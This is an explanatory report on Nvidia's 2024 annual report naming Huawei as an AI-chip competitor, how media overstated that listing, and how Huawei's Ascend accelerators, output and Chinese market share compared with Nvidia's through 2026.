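# Nvidia's 2024 annual report and its naming of Huawei as a competitor in AI chips

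## What Nvidia's report said about Huawei

On 21 February 2024 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in chips for artificial intelligence (AI), filed its annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a list of current competitors on page 9, Nvidia named Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, in four of five product categories. Huawei had not appeared in the lists of the previous three years. Reuters reported the change the next day and other outlets followed. Within the week, Chinese state media were reporting that Nvidia had named Huawei its "biggest competitor". The headlines claimed a good deal more than Nvidia had written. Many people took the listing as evidence that Chinese AI chips were advancing despite US export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods and technology to certain countries or companies.

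### The form, the two companies and the export rules

The document is a Form 10-K, the annual report that a US-listed company must file with the SEC so that investors can judge the company. SEC rules ask for an account of competitive conditions where these are material to understanding the business. Nvidia gives its account in about a page under the heading "Competition", before a long list of risks. A company risks little by naming a rival there, but if it leaves one out, shareholders may later complain that it hid a threat. The report, filed in February 2024, covered Nvidia's fiscal 2024, which ended on 28 January 2024 and roughly matches calendar year 2023.

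Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs for video games and later found them well suited to training and running AI models. Chips used for this purpose are called AI accelerators. Nvidia also sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run the rest of a server, and the switches, adapters and cables that join thousands of chips into one machine. Its systems-on-chip for cars, robots and game consoles combine several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea make the chips to Nvidia's designs.

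Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is best known for telephone networks and smartphones. It also designs AI accelerators (the Ascend line), CPUs that use technology from the British company Arm, and network switches, and it rents out computing power through its cloud business. Well before 2024, its products and services overlapped with most of what Nvidia sells.

The US government has restricted what Nvidia can sell and what Huawei can buy. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling controlled goods to listed organisations without a licence. The stated reason was national security, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Faces New AI Chip Challenge As Huawei Gains Ground In China*.

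In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100 and H100, then its most powerful accelerators, to China and Russia. In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued general rules that set performance thresholds for such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for Chinese customers that stayed within the thresholds. New rules in October 2023 also restricted those chips, along with the L4, L40 and L40S accelerators and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The new rules allowed a grace period, but according to the 2024 report, the government told Nvidia on 23 October that they applied immediately to five of its products.

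The licence requirement worked as a ban in practice, though it was formally less strict. A year later, in its report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia wrote that it had received no licences to ship these products to China. When Nvidia's staff drafted the list of competitors in early 2024, its best accelerators had needed a licence for China for more than a year, and the company had just lost the Chinese market for the A800 and H800, the versions it made to replace them there. Huawei could still sell its own chips in China.

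### The list on page 9

Nvidia introduced its list of competitors with a paragraph about companies that "provide or intend to provide" GPUs, CPUs and related products, so a company could be included for its plans alone. Nvidia then named companies in five categories.

| Category in the report for fiscal 2024 | Companies, in the order printed |
|---|---|
| GPUs, custom chips and other accelerated computing, including for AI | AMD, Huawei, Intel |
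| Large cloud companies whose own teams design AI hardware and software | Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu, Huawei, Microsoft |
| Arm-based CPUs | Amazon, Huawei, Microsoft |
| Systems-on-chip for servers, cars, autonomous machines and gaming devices | Ambarella, AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Qualcomm, Renesas, Samsung; also Tesla, as a company designing for its own products |
| Networking products | AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Huawei, Intel, Lumentum, Marvell |

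Nvidia listed the companies alphabetically, so Huawei appears between AMD and Intel among the makers of accelerators. Nvidia gave no market shares or sales for any of these companies and did not describe any of them with adjectives such as "main" or "leading". It introduced each group of names with "such as", so the names are examples and other companies might also belong in each group.

The cloud category covers companies that design some hardware for their own use, and several of these are also Nvidia's customers or partners, so a listed company is not necessarily taking sales away from Nvidia. Nvidia's *2022 annual report*, for instance, presented Alphabet and Amazon as partners in bringing AI to business users, and a few pages later listed both as competitors. Huawei qualified for that category by running a large cloud service and having a team that designed AI hardware for it.

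Nvidia names only three competitors in accelerators, the category closest to its core business. Two are AMD and Intel, the established American processor makers. By adding Huawei, Nvidia told investors that a Chinese company was now worth mentioning alongside them. Investors could learn a little from this, but not how good Huawei's chips were or how many it could make.

### Whether Huawei was new to the list

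The Reuters journalists Cherney and Nellis (2024) reported in *Nvidia identifies Huawei as top competitor for the first time in filing* that Nvidia had not identified Huawei as a top competitor before. Nvidia's earlier annual reports confirm this at least as far back as fiscal 2021. The list of competitors in its *2021 annual report* included no Chinese companies. Nvidia added Alibaba in the report for fiscal 2022 and Baidu in the report for fiscal 2023, both as cloud companies.

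| Report for | Categories | Names under Arm-based CPUs | Chinese companies anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | 4 | No such category | None |
| Fiscal 2022 | 4 | No such category | Alibaba |
| Fiscal 2023 | 5 | None | Alibaba, Baidu |
| Fiscal 2024 | 5 | Amazon, Huawei, Microsoft | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei |
| Fiscal 2025 | 5 | Amazon, Huawei, Microsoft | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei |
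| Fiscal 2026 | 5 | Amazon, Huawei, Microsoft | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei |

Huawei's four entries were part of a wider revision of Nvidia's list of competitors. The 2024 report also added Microsoft, which the fiscal 2023 report had not listed, in two categories. Nvidia dropped Applied Optoelectronics and Juniper Networks from the networking category and reworded several of the descriptions.

Nvidia's own expansion probably accounts for one of the four. Nvidia did not yet sell data-centre CPUs when it wrote its fiscal 2021 and 2022 reports, and neither list of competitors had a category for them. In the fiscal 2022 report, it said it planned to ship CPUs early in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2023 report added the category "Arm-based CPUs" but named no companies in it. Huawei, Amazon and Microsoft all appeared there the following year. In a later report, Nvidia dated the introduction of Grace, its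 first data-centre CPU, to 2023. Huawei had announced an Arm-based server processor, the Kunpeng 920, in January 2019, so the two companies became competitors in CPUs when Nvidia entered the business.

Nvidia's earlier omission of Huawei is another reason to treat the networking entry as weak evidence of progress. Nvidia had been in networking since it bought the Israeli-American company Mellanox in 2020, and it had listed Cisco and Arista as competitors from fiscal 2021 on. It left Huawei out for three years in a row, although Huawei was already a major maker of network equipment, including switches. Huawei's addition in 2024 therefore need not mean that its switches had improved.

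Neither explanation works for accelerators, because Nvidia had sold them throughout and Huawei had offered Ascend chips since before the fiscal 2021 report. Something changed during 2023 that led Nvidia to add Huawei's name. Huawei's chips may have become good enough to concern Nvidia. But the October 2023 rules had also just stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had been offering Chinese buyers in place of its best accelerators. That would have made Huawei a more serious rival in China even if its chips had not improved. Nvidia gave no reason in the report. It also declined to comment to Reuters, according to a copy of the Reuters story in Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper.

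### What Jensen Huang had said in December

The best clue to Nvidia's thinking is what Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, told reporters in Singapore on 6 December 2023, eleven weeks before the filing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sees Huawei as Formidable AI Chipmaking Rival, CEO Says* (2023), he named Huawei, Intel and a growing number of chip startups as "very formidable" competitors in the race to produce the best AI chips.

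Calling Huawei "formidable" goes further than listing it as a competitor, because it is a judgement of Huawei's strength. It also makes it less likely that Huawei's name was added to the report merely to tidy up the list. But Huang described Huawei as one of many competitors and did not rank it first.

Huang also had good reason to talk up the local companies that would supply China if Nvidia could not, because he wanted to keep selling there. Potkin (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia working closely with US to ensure new chips for China*, that at the same event Huang described Nvidia's work with the US government on new chips for China that would comply with the rules. Potkin put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market until then at more than 90 per cent, so Huang's remark about Huawei was more a forecast than a description of sales already lost.

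Bloomberg Law put the remark in the context of a "surprisingly advanced made-in-China smartphone processor" that had brought renewed attention to Huawei that year. Smartphone processors are systems-on-chip, but Nvidia's system-on-chip category, the only one that omits Huawei, does not cover phones. The product that had done most to create the impression of Chinese progress in 2023 therefore had no bearing on the four categories in which Nvidia listed Huawei.

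### From "competitor" to "biggest competitor"

The wording gradually became stronger. Cherney and Nellis called Huawei a "top competitor in several categories", adding the word "top" themselves. That description is defensible for accelerators, where Huawei is one of three companies named, but harder to defend for networking, where it is one of nine.

CNN's Laura He, in *Nvidia names Huawei a top competitor in major areas including AI chips*, also called Huawei a "top competitor", but correctly reported that Nvidia had named it in four of five categories and mentioned Huang's remark from two months earlier. Fortune's *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* (2024) limited the claim to China and hedged it with "perhaps", although Nvidia's list is not broken down by country. TechNode's *Nvidia identifies Huawei as major competitor in AI market* (2024) called Huawei a "major"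 competitor.

Euronews' *Nvidia names Huawei as rival in US filing* (2024) misleadingly paired the news about Huawei with older statements from Nvidia. It quoted the company's expectation of "an increasingly competitive environment in the future" and its warning that some competitors may have greater resources. Readers would naturally connect these statements with Huawei's addition to the list of competitors, but Nvidia had printed both almost word for word in its fiscal 2023 report, before it listed Huawei.

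Radio Free Asia's *Did NVIDIA describe Huawei as its 'biggest competitor'?* traced the mistaken claim that Nvidia had listed Huawei as its biggest competitor to a 23 February report by the Chinese-language service of Deutsche Welle, the German public broadcaster. Reference News, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the claim the next day, citing Deutsche Welle, and put "biggest competitor" in quotation marks, as if quoting the filing. The state-run Global Times also carried the claim, and Lianhe Zaobao in Singapore and United Daily News in Taiwan published similar reports.

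Radio Free Asia rated the claim "misleading". It confirmed that Huawei was new to the list and appeared in four of the five categories, but noted that Nvidia had not called it the "biggest" or a "major" competitor. The US government funded Radio Free Asia, which might make readers cautious about its verdict on Chinese media, but they can check this verdict against page 9.

It was also largely journalists who drew conclusions about Chinese chips from Nvidia's list, and they did not name any analysts they relied on. Fortune suggested that Huawei "could be swooping in to fill the gap" that US restrictions had opened in Nvidia's Chinese business. TechNode cited unspecified "industry analysis" for the view that the restrictions gave Huawei a chance to grow. Potkin had attributed much the same forecast about Chinese rivals to unnamed analysts in December, before the listing, so the forecast did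 not depend on it.

All of these arguments are about an opening in the market, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from someone else. This could be true even if Huawei's chips were worse than Nvidia's and not improving. The coverage included little about the technology itself beyond a comparison of Huawei's Ascend 910B with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

### The lists of 2025 and 2026

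Nvidia's annual report the following year repeated the Huawei entries word for word, in the same four categories. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Tags Huawei as a Major Rival Across Four Sectors, Including GPUs* (2025), citing the American broadcaster CNBC, reported that Nvidia had listed Huawei for the second year and portrayed Nvidia as "highly alert" to an emerging competitor. The repeated entries give no sign that Nvidia's level of alertness had changed.

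Nvidia's position in China had changed a great deal by its fiscal 2026 report. In that report, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's market for data-centre computing and wrote that the Chinese government was encouraging customers to buy from its "China-based competitors". But its list of competitors has the same four entries for Huawei as in 2024 and adds no other Chinese chip designer, which suggests that the list does not reflect how strong those competitors are.

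Nvidia evidently reuses its list of competitors each year, with only occasional changes. Apart from small corrections to company names, the list has stayed the same, including a grammatical error in the networking entry ("include such as") that has now appeared in three annual reports in a row. The list can show roughly when Nvidia first thought a rival worth mentioning, which for Huawei was some time between early 2023 and early 2024, but not whether that rival has become a stronger or weaker competitor since.

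## How Huawei's Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

In early 2024 Huawei's main AI accelerator was the Ascend 910B. On paper it was roughly as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and less than half as fast as the newer H100. It was also more than twice as fast at arithmetic as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 export rules. Huawei therefore looked like a more serious rival to customers who could buy only the H20 than to those who could buy the H100.

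### The Ascend 910B in early 2024

TSMC made Huawei's first data-centre accelerator, the Ascend 910 of 2019, in Taiwan. US rules cut off that supply in 2020, and Huawei redesigned the chip for production by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract manufacturer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two generations using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers. The redesigned chip, the 910B, first appeared in those documents in October 2022. Its fastest version could perform up to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 320 trillion for the original.

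CSET concluded that only three-quarters of this gain was real. A higher clock speed added 40 trillion operations per second, and extra circuits in each core added 20 trillion. The other 20 trillion came from Huawei changing which operations it counted. The 910B also had fewer active cores, between 20 and 25 instead of 30 to 32. Either SMIC's process left too many cores faulty, or Huawei had made the chip smaller to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

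| | Ascend 910B | A100 | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 280–400 | 312 | 148 | 989.5 |
| Memory | 32 or 64 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | up to 1.6 | up to 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Chip-to-chip link (GB per second) | 392 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Manufacturing process | SMIC, 7 nm | TSMC, 7 nm | TSMC, 4 nm class | TSMC, 4 nm class |

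The 910B's link speed is the least certain figure because it comes from an unofficial database entry, EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910B*. All the arithmetic figures are theoretical maximums that chips rarely reach in use.

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its 16-bit rate is half as high, which gives the same score. Since October 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, and the A100 is just over that limit. An H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368. The rules also set lower limits for chips with a high density of computing power, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under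 those too.

The fastest 910B scores 400 × 16 = 6,400 and the slowest 4,480. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell a chip like the fastest 910B in China. The H100 scores 15,832, about two and a half times the fastest 910B's score.

Total processing performance does not measure memory, and Nvidia made use of that in the H20. A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed usually limits the speed of this stage. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory again, so memory bandwidth is often the limit.

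If the weights take up 48 GB, an H20 can read them in 12 milliseconds, which allows about 83 tokens per second for a single user. A 910B with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second needs 30 milliseconds, which allows about 33 tokens per second. Operators serve many users with each read of the weights, so total throughput is higher on both chips, but the H20 keeps an advantage wherever memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. A Chinese company choosing between the two had reason to prefer the H20 for decode and, if its engineers could get the software to work, the 910B for training and prefill. The H100 was better than the 910B on every line of the table.

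### Software and the linking of chips

Programmers use Nvidia's accelerators through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has built up since the 2000s. Huawei's equivalent, first released in 2018, is the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks (CANN). It translates programs written in AI frameworks such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, judged in 2026 that CANN was still years behind CUDA.

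Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, on a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another.

Immature software is a bigger problem for training a model than for serving a finished one, because training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one fault can halt them all. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they and DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has, however, trained its own large models on Ascend chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters.

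Huawei has tried to close this gap. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech to a Huawei conference, Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised to open most of CANN's code to outside developers by the end of 2025. Huawei's newest chips also support the style of parallel programming that CUDA relies on. By October 2026 Huawei's chip-design subsidiary was arguing that the software barrier had fallen over the previous 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Register. By then DeepSeek had released tools to help other developers use Ascend. That is better evidence than Huawei's own assessment, since DeepSeek had earlier given up on using Ascend for training.

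Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in networking. Its CloudMatrix384 system, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in one rack. Each 910C packages two processor dies (pieces of silicon) together and can perform 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with up to 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's system can therefore perform about 1.7 times as many operations per second as 72 B200s, but it needs more than five times as many chips and four times the power.

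Large systems also need many more switches and optical connections, and Epoch AI notes that they break down more often than a single rack. Xu acknowledged that existing optical cables were not reliable enough for the even larger systems Huawei was planning, and said its engineers had redesigned the parts.

### Huawei's tests of the 910C

The most detailed published measurements of the 910C come from Huawei itself. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on part of a CloudMatrix384 system. The team, from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, measured prefill and decode separately, mostly with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. They compared their results with figures published for Nvidia's H100 by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, and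 for Nvidia's H800 by DeepSeek.

| Result per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, ordinary conditions (tokens per second) | 5,655 | 6,288 | – |
| Prefill, work spread evenly (tokens per second) | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode (tokens per second) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Prefill, work spread evenly (tokens per second per trillion operations of peak arithmetic) | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
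| Decode (tokens per second per trillion operations of peak arithmetic) | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The 910C was about 10 per cent slower than the H100 in each comparison and about 15 per cent slower than DeepSeek's best figures for the H800. It was faster than the average DeepSeek reported for its live service, 1,850 tokens per second in decode, but a live service has to handle uneven traffic, unlike a test.

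Zuo and colleagues emphasise the last two rows of the table, where the 910C leads because each result is divided by the chip's peak arithmetic. This is a fair measure of how well engineers use their hardware, but customers pay for tokens, not for efficiency relative to that peak. The measure also favours the 910C in decode, where memory is often the limit. The 910C's memory bandwidth is 3.2 TB per second, close to the H100's 3.35, so its decode speed should be similar despite its lower peak arithmetic.

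Nobody ran the chips side by side, so small differences in the figures mean little. The groups used different batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), and the figures for evenly spread work on the 910C and H100 are projections. The decode figures for those two chips also assume that the system correctly guesses 70 per cent of the tokens it predicts in advance.

Some of the smaller tests are more informative. For a core operation in DeepSeek's model, Huawei's routine used 65.4 per cent of the Ascend's peak arithmetic, against 66.7 per cent for DeepSeek's routine on the H800. Combining results from 256 processors took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 360 on a cluster of H800s. With enough expert tuning, CANN could come close to CUDA on a particular model, and Huawei's network was faster than the H800 cluster's. But Huawei's own engineers optimised the system for one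 model, which most customers could not do.

### Who made the dies and the memory

Huawei drew attention in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a smartphone processor made in China for its Mate 60 Pro. SMIC made it on the same kind of 7-nanometre process as the 910B. The phone was good evidence that SMIC could make advanced chips, but not that it could make many AI accelerators. CSET pointed out that SMIC's capacity was so limited that Huawei had to choose between phone chips and AI chips.

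US controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC instead uses older machines to print a pattern in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips, meaning the share that work, had reached nearly 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to TrendForce. The earlier figure dates from around the time Nvidia filed its report.

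Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that lets 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. A manufacturer that can make phone chips at a profit may therefore still struggle to make AI accelerators.

Huawei got around part of the problem by obtaining dies from Taiwan. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, circumventing US controls. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The 910C is therefore good evidence of Huawei's skill in chip design and networking, but much weaker evidence of progress in Chinese manufacturing.

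Huawei also relied on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator that feeds it data quickly. The US government restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, most of them for Huawei, and that more were smuggled in afterwards. At the start of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was still making too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

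### How many chips Huawei made

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later put the 2025 figure at 800,000. The estimates may differ because Kessler's covered only what Chinese factories could make and left out chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's dies and stockpiled memory. Kessler did not explain how the department reached its number.

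Epoch AI worked out its estimate for 2026 from the supply of memory, and arrived at 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 chips of a model called the 950PR, a planned shipment figure reported by Tom's Hardware, with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 910Cs, with memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 chips of a model called the 950DT, with Chinese HBM
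- 80,000 more 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

The smuggling figures are very rough because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

The same group estimated that Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and each is much more powerful. In peak arithmetic performance, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or about 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for the two companies to be level.

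### The chips of 2026

Xu announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025, two chips with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB at 1.6 TB per second and went into mass production in early 2026. The 950DT, for decode and training, has up to 144 GB at 4 TB per second, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of that year. Xu said both chips could reach a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or twice that with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for running a trained model.

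Huawei's new accelerators score 8,000 on total processing performance (1,000 × 8). Their predecessor, the 910C, with 780 trillion 16-bit operations, scores 12,480, so the new chips are about a third weaker by this measure, probably because Huawei lost its supply of dies from TSMC. Huawei shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, which Epoch AI thinks it did to get a better yield from SMIC. The new chips also have faster links between chips, support for 4-bit arithmetic and, in the 950DT, more memory bandwidth.

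The versions on sale can be weaker than the ones Xu described. Huawei lists a server with eight 950DTs and a combined peak of 6,430 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 800 trillion per chip, a fifth less than Xu's figure. Each chip has 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB.

Even at its full specification, the 950DT has about half the arithmetic throughput of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times as many as the 950DT, and has twice the memory bandwidth. But at the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

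Huawei again hopes to make up for weaker chips with larger systems. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also scheduled for the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, the NVL144, and 56.8 times as many chips. By those figures, each Huawei chip would have about 12 per cent of the power of each Nvidia chip. But Nvidia was counting the two dies in each package separately at the time, so the share of a complete package's power is about 6 per cent, or one seventeenth. Epoch AI independently expects a gap of about 17.5 times by 2027.

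In a system this large, chips that are far apart have to share connections, which can slow them down, whereas all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei has not published figures showing how much performance its system loses as a result.

The most favourable result for the new chips came in December 2026. In *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, Downing (2026) reported the Chinese AI company MiniMax's claim that its M4 model generated 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as fast as rival models on Nvidia's GB300. The models differ, so the result largely reflects M4, which MiniMax designed to need less HBM. Such a comparison also depends heavily on the software running on the Nvidia side, as the GB300 figures of 1,920 and 9,228 show. Still, a Chinese developer can evidently get useful speeds from a 950DT by designing a model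 to suit it.

In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chips forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit performance of one of them, the 960PR (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). Xu had earlier promised 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for that generation, and twice that would still be well short of the B300. The first of the new chips, the 960DT, is due in early 2027, according to ServerNews. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028 with a memory bandwidth of 14.4 TB per second, compared with 22 TB per second for Nvidia's Rubin, due in the second half of 2026.

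Xu concedes that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones and that Huawei cannot make enough of them even for China. He has also said that China will lag in chip manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Rubin. To compensate, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship its own stacked processors in 2028, built on a much denser process.

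## What sales figures show about competition in China

In the year after Nvidia named Huawei as a competitor, its revenue from Chinese customers doubled. Nvidia lost sales in China later, after the US government required a licence to export its H20 chip in April 2025 and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. By the first half of 2026, Huawei had nearly caught up with Nvidia in accelerators shipped in China.

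### Sales in China before the filing

The best-known sale of Ascend chips before February 2024 was small. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company and long-standing Nvidia customer, had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips for 200 servers in August, for about 450 million yuan ($62 million). Baidu placed the order two months before the October 2023 export rules, so it was preparing for a shortage it had not yet faced.

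Nvidia's sales in China fell by far more than the value of Baidu's order. On the day of the filing, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that China had made up a mid-single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Three months earlier, she had put the usual share of China and other restricted destinations at 20 to 25 per cent. Data-centre revenue in the January quarter was $18.4 billion, so the difference between 5 and 20 per cent is about $2.8 billion, more than 40 times the value of the order. Nvidia lost most of that revenue because it could no longer ship the A800 and H800.

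### The H20 and the year after the filing

Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in early 2024 at $12,000 to $15,000 per card, according to Reuters, close to the price of Huawei's 910B. In May Reuters reported that Nvidia had cut its prices because supply was plentiful and demand weak, and that some H20s were selling for over 10 per cent less than the 910B. These discounts are the most direct evidence from that year that Huawei was putting pressure on Nvidia.

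The H20 nevertheless sold well. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported a forecast by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, for about $12 billion, while Huawei would sell about 550,000 910Bs. Nvidia's accounts show a strong year too. In its report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia gave these figures for customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Change | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
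|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (to January 2024) | $12.3 billion | – | 20% |
| 2025 (to January 2025) | $25.0 billion | +103% | 19% |
| 2026 (to January 2026) | $19.7 billion | −21% | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew almost as fast as its total revenue in fiscal 2025, which began a few weeks before the company filed its 2024 annual report. Its sales in China therefore did not fall immediately after it named Huawei as a competitor.

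These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for gamers and chips for cars, not just AI chips. Nvidia also changed its method in late 2025. It previously assigned revenue to the place where it billed the customer, which gave $10.3 billion for fiscal 2024 and $17.1 billion for fiscal 2025, a rise of 66 per cent, compared with 103 per cent under the new method. Neither method tracks where the chips end up. For example, if a manufacturer based in China builds servers for a buyer abroad, Nvidia now counts the sale as Chinese.

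### How Nvidia lost the market

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supplies it no longer had buyers for.

The US licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in August 2025, but few sales followed. At the end of that month, Fortune (2025) reported that some Chinese customers had been cleared to buy the H20 and that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter just ended. US officials wanted at least 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales but never published a rule requiring it. In the next quarter, H20 sales were about $50 million. According to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift, a software company, geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China prevented large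 orders. Nvidia's sales under the August licences totalled about $60 million, or roughly 5,000 cards at early 2024 prices.

By then the Chinese government was discouraging customers from buying Nvidia's chips. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features in exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. That month China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia, by selling Chinese customers degraded products as US rules required, had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox.

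In December 2025 the US government changed direction and said it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The licence it granted in February 2026 covered only small amounts for named customers. Each H200 must pass through the United States for inspection and is therefore subject to a 25 per cent import tariff, a cost Nvidia was unsure it could pass on. When Nvidia filed its fiscal 2026 report later that month, it had earned nothing from the H200 licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. It wrote that it could not make a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve, and that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the market.

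Nvidia's later results show no recovery in China. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that China was already promoting its own chips when Jensen Huang visited Beijing in May 2026, during a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In August Nvidia left Chinese data-centre computing out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter. It did so again on 17 November, according to the press release reprinted by TechPowerUp as *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue had still more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion for the quarter reported that day, so losing a large market in China had not stopped its growth.

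### IDC's count of accelerators

The most detailed figures for the whole Chinese market come from reports by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* give the figures for 2025. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

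| Supplier | Accelerators shipped in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
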